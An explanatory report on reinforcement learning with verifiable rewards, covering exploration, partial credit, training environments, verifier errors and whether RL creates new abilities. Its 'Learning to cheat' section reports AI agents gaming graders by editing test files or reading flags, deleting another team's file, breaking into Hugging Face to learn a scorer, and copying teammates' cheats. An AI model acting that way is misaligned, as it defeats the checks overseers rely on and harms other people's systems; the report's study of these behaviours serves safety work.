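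Researchers call the difficulty of finding a first success the exploration problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes four training methods tried on a task that the base model never solved. Two estimated the value of each intermediate step, and the researchers trained these for about five times as long as the others. All four ended with a success rate of zero. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods taught it the task. Estimating the value of intermediate steps probably didn't help because the estimates came from further attempts, which also failed.

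A low success rate is less of an obstacle than a rate of zero, but it can require much more training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this effect with very small language models that had learned from 9 million simple puzzle games. In one puzzle, a chest blocks the way out. A key usually opens it, but after the key has failed twice, a hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often players in the training games switched to the hammer at that point.

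Nine of 10 training runs with small groups learned to make the switch when it appeared in 1 in 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in at most 1 in 232. Training made the switch rarer in those 90 runs because the key kept earning rewards.

The researchers could predict a run's success from the number of groups, over the whole run, that they expected to contain an attempt that switched and won. A run with about 10 such groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch, a run with about 35 had a 50% chance, and a run with about 80 had a 90% chance. The researchers then retried a switch that no run had learned, with four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned it.

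If the figure of 35 held for a task with a success rate of one in 1,000, a model would need about 35,000 attempts, in groups of 8, to have an even chance of learning it. At a success rate of one in a million, it would need about 35 million. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the threshold moved when the researchers changed the learning rate or the model's size. Their largest model also had 85 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading commercial one.

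Group size also mattered. With a total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when each group held 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when each held 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so many small groups use the attempts more efficiently than a few large ones.

Learning also tended to happen all at once. Most runs learned to switch tools in all nine puzzles tested or in none. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes something similar in full-size training on mathematics, where hard problems stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable. Repeated failure during training is therefore weak evidence that a model will never learn a task.

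It is also hard to tell which problems a model truly cannot solve. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems on all 64 attempts. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable and found that the model did improve on them, at about a third of the usual rate. Some failures occur because the model has too few tokens to reason with. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), giving a model 64,000 tokens per attempt instead of 16,000 reduced the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%.

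### Easier tasks and partial credit

Developers can give a model easier tasks first and harder ones as it improves, which is called a curriculum. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a project that trained without a curriculum for 156 steps on a task its base model could not do even occasionally. It recommends checking before training that the model passes the same task on some attempts and fails on others.

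A curriculum can also form without anyone planning it. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), researchers trained models on multiplication problems of mixed lengths. The models learned to multiply short numbers first, which made longer ones learnable. Progress was steady when the mixture contained every length, but when it skipped some, the models went long periods without improving on the longest numbers, and in some cases never improved. A model can thus come to do tasks it could not do at the start, if training includes enough problems of intermediate difficulty. Whether it gains a new ability this way or only brings out an old one is a separate dispute, and the evidence from mathematics is relevant to it.

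Partial credit is another way to get training started. A program that passes 7 of its 10 tests could earn 0.7 instead of 0, so attempts that all fail overall can still receive different rewards. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used this on coding tasks that its model had never solved, first rewarding the share of tests passed and then only complete solutions. After a long search, the model suddenly found the main strategy and learned to solve nearly all the tasks in the family. Partial credit separated better failures from worse ones, which further failed attempts could not do in the experiment with zero rewards.

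Jayadas and colleagues compared partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards in a different setting. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often with several linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They tested three rewards, with three training runs each, and kept everything else the same.

The all-or-nothing reward, exact match, gave 1 only if the answer had the same words as the reference answer. A second reward, token-F1, gave credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", two of the model's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3, and both reference words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.8, while exact match would give 0. The other partial-credit reward was the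 same as token-F1, except that a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1.

The table shows the share of questions that the models answered exactly right, averaged over seven test sets and three runs, within the first 180 training steps.

| Reward used in training | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% |
| Exact match | 27.1% |
| Token-F1 | 30.5% |
| Token-F1 with credit for format | 30.7% |

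Training with exact match gave the worst results in all three comparisons, even though the models were also tested on exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact answers were so rare that most groups of five attempts contained none. They could not check this directly because they did not record the spread of rewards within groups. However, the updates to the model were smallest under exact match in every comparison. Much of the difference in results came from attempts that never reached an answer. On questions needing several searches, 22.8% of attempts ended this way after exact-match training, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other rewards.

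The result is suggestive at best. It comes from one small model, and one of the exact-match runs caught up with longer training, reaching 31.8%, so exact match may just be slow to start. Larger groups might also have solved the problem. An earlier study of models with at least 3 billion parameters found the opposite, because models trained on token-F1 stopped giving final answers.

Research on code also suggests that partial credit mostly helps early in training. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), models that earned credit for each test they passed learned faster at first, but ended up solving almost the same set of tasks as models that earned credit only for passing every test. Partial credit can also teach the wrong thing. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for exactly three bullet points that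 mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three conditions earns 2/3, even though the user would have to reject it. Similarly, a hacking attack that completes nine of ten stages has not captured the flag, though partial credit for those stages could still help a model get far enough to find the tenth.

### Where human text still comes in

Human text contributes most by giving the model its starting ability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a base model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the same project, this let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. Some of the text was not human, because the web pages DeepSeek collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

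Reinforcement learning may start to work after a model has trained on relatively little text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters and tried reinforcement learning at various points during pre-training. After 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on primary-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs at that stage did not improve at all.

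Harder problems required more training on text before reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, Bansal and colleagues found that a model four times larger started out better but gained little more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the gain much more. A shortage of relevant text could therefore limit later reinforcement learning in a subject, even if text in general were plentiful. However, these models were small, and 10 billion tokens is a tiny fraction of the text that leading developers use.

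People also write many of the tasks. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, with reference answers, as well as 17,000 programming problems and 8,000 software faults from real projects. The original tests for thousands of the programming problems were not public, so DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated new ones. It then used previously submitted solutions, both correct and incorrect, to remove bad tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no good way to check them.

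The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens and totalled about 3 million tokens, roughly one five-millionth of the pretraining text. A model can attempt the same question many times and can learn from each new group of attempts. For arithmetic and some logic puzzles, a program can write the questions as well as mark the answers.

Worked solutions are useful but not always necessary. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none during reinforcement learning, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, first imitated thousands of more readable solutions, most of which came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek kept the attempts with correct answers, and people and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. Imitating these examples lowered the model's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems from 77.9% to 59.0%, and more reinforcement learning recovered most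 of the loss. The finished model scored 79.8%, so the examples did little for this kind of mathematics, though the full sequence of training stages made the model much better at competitive programming.

Good examples may matter more when tasks are so long that a first success is unlikely. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the first examples very carefully, as OpenAI did for o1, but says this is unlikely to be enough for tasks that give no feedback for hours or days.

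The cycle of attempts and marks itself uses no human text, because the model writes the attempts and the verifier needs only the answer or the tests. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the model wrote about 27 billion tokens of practice material. A company that wanted ten times as much practice would need more computing power and probably more tasks, but not ten times as much human writing.

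AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go without human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it was given the rules of each game and played against itself, starting with random moves. Within 24 hours it played all three games better than any human, and it beat a world-champion program in each.

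Board games suit this approach unusually well. Even when both sides move at random, some games end in a win, so training can reward wins from the start. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the player, so the games get harder as the player gets better, and wins and losses both stay common.

A language model that began by choosing tokens at random would almost never succeed. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. There may be many correct answers, but far too few to make success likely. Pretraining on human text narrows the search so that some early attempts succeed. Mathematics problems do not get harder as the model improves, so developers have to find or generate new ones that it can only sometimes solve.

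## What a subject needs before it can be trained this way

Chess suits reinforcement learning because a program can apply the rules and score the result, reset the board instantly, and run millions of games in parallel. Few kinds of work outside board games have all of these features. A subject that lacks even one of these features is harder to train on, even when everyone agrees on what counts as success.

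### Checking must be easier than solving

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. The gap is small for some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as calculating it. Other ideas take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

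People can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes tasks that a program can check without a known answer, such as a coding task that includes tests, from tasks it can check only because someone already knows the answer. A model can practise on solved problems and then try unsolved ones, but to practise on unsolved problems directly, it needs a check that works without the answer.

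Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the 11 fit and measure the outer hexagon without being given the best arrangement.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is. A task is highly verifiable if people agree on what counts as a good solution, a program can check a solution in seconds and many at once, and the score closely follows quality. It also helps if the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

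Wei's evidence is that nearly all the popular AI tests of the past decade were easy to mark, and AI has now solved most of them. But as he notes, researchers seldom adopt tests that are hard to mark, so we can't tell from this record how much worse AI would have done on them.

### Attempts must be repeatable

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, sets three conditions for an AI to practise a task well. The developer must be able to restart the task, make many attempts efficiently, and score each one automatically. Karpathy compares AI with 1980s computing, which automated work that people could describe in exact rules, such as bookkeeping. He expects AI to advance fastest in work it can practise.

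Dwarkesh Patel adds a stricter condition, which he calls "grindability". A developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that starts every attempt from the same point and always responds to the same action in the same way. Coding meets this condition easily. A developer can take a software project with a missing feature and make a thousand copies, each in a container (a sealed package holding the project and everything it needs to run). An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, then tries to add the feature in each copy.

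Running the copies in parallel saves time. A thousand half-hour attempts take half an hour on a thousand machines, but about three weeks one after another. The identical starting point matters because GRPO, the training method described above, scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. Suppose a thousand agents try to buy the last ticket to a concert on a real website. One succeeds, perhaps only because it had a faster connection, and the other 999 fail. Training would then reinforce whatever the successful agent happened to do.

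Patel's harder cases are building a business, winning a lawsuit and helping a candidate win an election. Each has a result that people can check, but it takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. A person can learn something from a single campaign, but current training methods need far more examples, so Patel thinks they will make little progress in a subject until someone builds a replayable version of it.

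Computer systems often meet these conditions, which is one reason hacking suits this kind of training so well. A developer can copy a vulnerable server, let a model attack the copy, and restore it afterwards.

### How computer use caught up

Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. He thinks progress has been slow partly because live websites block automated visitors that arrive in large numbers, and partly because pretraining data includes far less good visual material than text.

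Developers can get around the blocking by building their own copies of Gmail, Slack and other common programs. When Patel wrote, people had to do much of this by hand, which made it slow and expensive. He expected rapid progress once models could write accurate copies themselves.

By 2026, models had become fairly good at computer use, though they were still unreliable over long tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026) used automatic checks to test them on desktop software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, earning 88.4% of the available reward on average, but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

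Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) thought existing tests were too short and unrealistic, so they introduced a harder one in *OSWorld2.0*. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. One score counts only tasks in which the model passes every checkpoint, and another gives partial credit for the share it passes.

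A model's partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. If a model had an independent 97.5% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be 97.5%, but it would complete only about half the tasks, since 0.975²⁷ is about 0.50.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on this test, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. These scores probably include partial credit, because Epoch AI describes the rate of full completion as low even for leading models. Even so, the newer model gets most of the way through a 1.6-hour task in 40 minutes, so this is no longer a subject where training has stalled.

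The improvement fits Patel's prediction but doesn't confirm his explanation. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and does not say how much the practice on copied websites contributed.

A few copied programs would probably not be enough to train a generally capable agent, which needs a wide range of environments. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model, had a reported score of 52.3% on the original OSWorld test but completed only 5.7% of tasks in *OpenComputer*. Another, EvoCUA-8B, fell from 46.1% to 10.9%. Some of the drop may reflect harder tasks, but it suggests that skill with one set of programs carries over poorly to others, at least in small models.

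### A second data wall?

Environments also become less useful as a model improves, because a task teaches the model very little once it passes almost every time. Developers must therefore keep finding harder tasks. If they cannot find enough, reinforcement learning could face its own data shortage.

David Hall of Open Athena, a group that develops open language models, argues that the shortage is already serious for anyone outside the large companies. Developers could pretrain models on an enormous public store of text that people had written for other reasons. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that reinforcement learning uses tasks instead of documents, and people have had little reason to record tasks in a reusable form. For example, no one can recreate the situation in which somebody booked a holiday, because the prices and the traveller's plans have since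 changed.

Software is the main exception. Programmers keep old versions of their projects, describe the faults they want to fix and write tests for the repairs. SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI coding, takes its tasks from these records. The selection started with a little over 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 Python projects.

Only 11,407 of the changes had been accepted, were linked to a description of a problem and came with a change to a test. About 80% of those failed for practical reasons, such as software that no longer ran, leaving 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 experienced programmers to review 1,699 of them. The reviewers flagged more than two-thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious problems, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were faulty too.

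If the same shares held for all 2,294 tasks, about 560 would be sound, or one for every 160 pull requests. Hall therefore compares the work more to manufacturing than to cleaning web text. Often the missing information was never written down, so filtering can't recover it.

Developers can avoid much of this by having a program generate the tasks, which researchers call procedural generation. For example, a program might multiply two large prime numbers and ask the model to recover them. The problem is quick to create and check, and larger primes make it harder. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), by Stojanovski and colleagues, is a library of more than 100 generators, each with its own checker, in subjects such as algebra, logic, geometry and games. It can supply as many problems as a developer wants, but each generator only produces variations on one kind of puzzle, and somebody has to think of each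 new kind.

A model can also invent its own tasks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) used one model to set problems and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the correct output. The model can then turn these into three kinds of problem: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

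The model earns a reward for setting problems at the right difficulty. If it solves a problem on every attempt or on none, it earns nothing for setting it. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The problems therefore become harder as the solver improves, much as an opponent does in self-play. The trained model did better at coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems people chose.

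This is strong evidence that practice in code can continue without new tasks from humans, though the model had already learned from human text in pretraining. It is weaker evidence for other subjects, because running a program shows what the program does but not how a customer would react to an email.

### Buying and building environments

For realistic work, developers often have to pay people to build environments. Patel estimates that laboratories spend billions of dollars on them. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued that good environments had become the bottleneck in AI progress. They run Mechanize, which builds environments, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

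They compare two earlier systems to show the importance of training material. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3, but it had practised only Go and could do nothing else. GPT-3 had learned from text and could write essays, translate and program. They worry that companies will spend more on reinforcement learning without improving the tasks.

Besiroglu and colleagues give the job of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running, as an example of a better task. A simple environment might check only that a server starts. A realistic one would also test whether the system keeps working when a machine fails, resists attack and handles a sudden rise in traffic. They think building a realistic environment takes specialists working full-time for months, and they blame simple tests for the fragile code that the AI tools of 2025 often wrote.

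Prime Intellect, a startup, is trying to make environments easier to share. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes the main difficulty as deciding which parts of a complicated system to simulate fully and which to imitate roughly. A full simulation is more realistic but uses more computing power. A public hub would save developers from rebuilding environments that others have already built.

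Models can already do parts of this work. DeepSeek had a model write test generators for thousands of programming problems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that models can often finish very large software projects when the result is easy to check. Copying an existing application is such a project, because a program can compare the copy with the original. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can create a website and then test whether its features work. This suggests that copied applications will become much cheaper to build.

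Writing the grader is riskier. If a model wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a calendar program with that error and then a test that expects the same wrong answer for 1900. The program will then pass. Using a different model to write the test helps only if that model doesn't make the same error.

A task shortage therefore seems to depend more on what new tasks cost to make in each subject than on a fixed stock running out. In mathematics and code, programs and models can produce many tasks cheaply. A faithful copy of a company's operations costs far more to build, and its builders need to know how the company works.

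### What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier can pass a wrong attempt (a false accept), for example because the tests miss a fault. It can also fail a correct one (a false reject), perhaps because the answer is "1/2" and the answer key has "0.5".

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much error GRPO can tolerate. Their result depends on a single number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

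J = (share of correct attempts accepted) − (share of wrong attempts accepted)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that decides by coin toss has J = 0, because it accepts half of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones. If J is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong attempts than of correct ones.

If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, the researchers find that training changes it at the rate

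dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when J is above 0. When J is below 0, they become more common until the model almost always fails, and when J is exactly 0, the model drifts without learning.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. A model that gets 25% of its programs right will pass on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 37.5% of attempts. Wrong programs account for 15 of those 37.5 percentage points, so they receive two-fifths of the rewards. The model still learns, because a correct program is much more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

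The verifier's errors slow learning. The gap between the average advantage of a correct attempt and that of a wrong one is J/σ, which here is 0.7/0.484, or about 1.45. With a perfect verifier it would be 2.31, so the model starts learning at about 63% of the normal speed. The table applies the same formula to this verifier at other levels of model skill.

| Model's true success rate | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | Learning speed compared with a perfect verifier |
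|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 70% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% |
| 10% | 67% | 47% |
| 1% | 96% | 17% |

The same verifier does much more damage on hard problems because there are far more wrong attempts it can accept by mistake. Hard coding problems also tend to have worse tests. Rad and colleagues warn that on the hardest ones, passing the tests may be almost unrelated to being correct.

False rejects are a particular problem late in training. Without them, the rate of wrong answers eventually falls with the square of training time, so ten times as much training cuts it a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold when there are some false rejects. When a model is nearly always right, its rare mistakes would otherwise stand out, but they are mixed in with correct answers that also received zero.

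In theory, a verifier's errors change how long learning takes but not where it ends, as long as J stays above 0. The researchers tested this by adding artificial errors to the scores of a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But the model was small and the errors were random. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to cause it.

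### Learning to cheat

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a coding task succeed 30% of the time. It could instead edit the test file so that every test passes, which works 95% of the time. If 5% of its attempts do this at first, the average reward is 0.3325 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. Attempts that edit the file get an average advantage of about +1.31, and honest attempts get about −0.07, so training will make the model edit the file more often.

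The formula for J gives the same answer if honest attempts replace correct ones and cheats replace wrong ones, since 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65. This can happen even if the verifier makes no random errors. The advantage of cheating also grows as the task gets harder, because honest attempts succeed less often while the trick keeps working. Training in effect searches for weaknesses in the verifier, so the model can learn to routinely exploit a flaw that an ordinary user would never find.

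Cheating is common in practice. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 leading models at cybersecurity exercises. Under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so the checker accepted about a fifth of the attempts that had not earned a pass. Some models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions, and others by reading the flag from the system running the test. Stricter instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but made four of the models cheat more.

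Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for 20 models on ordinary tasks that offered a chance to cheat. The test had 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows the share of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
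|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. But the difference between 1% and 60% is real, and shows that developers can train a capable model that seldom cheats on tasks like these. The results don't measure how often each model cheated during training, when its developer may have caught and corrected it.

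Reward hacking slows useful progress because training makes the model better at exploiting the reward instead of doing the task. The reported score keeps rising, so the developer may not notice for some time. Skilled people then have to read through the model's attempts, repair the environment and perhaps repeat the training. This work grows with the number of environments.

The habit is also dangerous in itself. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area met its target by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which harmed the people it was working for. An agent that can hack may also attack other people's systems to get a better score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's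 scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

A more general worry is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking. A model may learn to infer what its grader rewards and do that, instead of learning what the designers intended. It would then do well on safety tests for the same reason it did well in training, so its results would reveal little about how it would behave in situations it classified as ungraded.

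Researchers disagree about how far cheating spreads into other bad behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The paper's own experiment produced cheating without other kinds of serious misbehaviour.

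The hints may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic's model was trained on text about cheating before it practised. Anthropic also found three ways to prevent the wider harm: stopping the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with being untrustworthy in general.

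Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

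Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on new problems with no examples in front of them, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one accepted. A company that lets its agents share work would therefore have to remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as mark them wrong.

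## Does this training go beyond what human text taught? The evidence from mathematics

If RLVR only brings out abilities that the base model already had, which researchers call elicitation, a shortage of text would eventually limit how good models get at mathematics and hacking, even with a flawless verifier and endless tasks. If RLVR can also create new abilities, the shortage matters much less.

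Mathematics offers the best evidence. Researchers can use thousands of problems with known answers to compare models before and after training, and in 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of problems that no person had solved.

### Counting rare successes

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them on 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%. With 256 attempts at each problem, its chance of never solving a given problem is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is about 99%.

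Now suppose reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves one of the two problems and never solves the other. It scores 50% no matter how many attempts it gets.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model sometimes solved. Researchers therefore use pass@k at large k as a rough measure of what a model can do at all.

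To estimate it, they make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n would all be failures.

### The case for elicitation

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and six problem sets ranging from primary-school questions to the AIME competition. They also tested coding and problems with pictures.

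The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts per problem (k) reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Six versions of the training method gave similar results.

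Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would hit the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the models' reasoning. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest primary-school problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. This was also true for 5 out of 6 of the hardest AIME problems. The researchers found the same pattern in coding, where guessing is almost useless because a program must pass every test.

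Each base model could solve nearly every AIME problem that its trained version solved, and it gave the trained version's solutions a high probability. RLVR seemed to make the models more likely to choose the better solutions among those they could already produce.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. So a model can gain abilities after pretraining, but this one gained them from more text, written by a stronger model.

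These results cover small models and fairly short training. One of the coding models trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues found that making 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 helped slightly. They left open whether much more training would let a model outperform its base model.

### Longer training and better bookkeeping

Researchers at NVIDIA tested longer training in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On many tasks, the trained model still outperformed the starting model when both were allowed many attempts at each problem. It also solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

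The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model's advantage shrank or disappeared as k grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had also learned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment shows that RLVR can add to a distilled model, which is not quite the same as adding to what human text taught.

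A fall in overall pass@256 can also hide gains. If training lets a model solve 5 new problems out of 100 but makes it fail 8 that it used to solve, the score falls by 3 points. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made the model able to solve some that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but unable to solve others that it had solved before.

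The researchers then trained only on problems that the model had failed to solve in eight attempts. They presumably selected these problems before training, since the model needs some later success to learn from. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's score on two difficult tests. Training on problems that the model often solved already could lower pass@256, apparently because the model came to rely too much on one approach.

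*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method to preserve a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's benefit came from preserving this ability. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore be partly due to a fault in training that developers can reduce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

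### When old skills become a new ability

These papers assume a fairly clear line between bringing out an ability and creating one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. A long solution fails if any of its steps fails, so a small improvement at each step can make the whole solution much more likely to succeed.

Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and a problem needs 50 steps. If the steps are independent, the model will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a pass@256 test, which counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. If practice on shorter problems raises the model's reliability to 98% per step, it will solve the same problem in about 36% of attempts. Judged by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

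Which abilities look new also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. With enough attempts, even a program that typed at random would eventually produce a correct proof, but an attacker who succeeded once in a billion years would not worry anyone. For practical purposes, raising a success rate from one in 70,000 to one in three creates an ability, whether or not researchers call it new.

Human text could still set a limit in this example, because the model might never learn a kind of step that was missing from its pretraining. Pass@k on competition problems can't show how far that limit is from today's models, because people wrote those problems and already knew how to solve them. Unsolved problems are a better test.

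### A verifier for unsolved problems

Open problems have no answer key, but most ask for a proof, which a proof checker such as Lean can check. Someone first writes the claim in Lean's formal language. For example, the claim that two even numbers add up to an even number becomes "if a = 2m and b = 2n for whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k."

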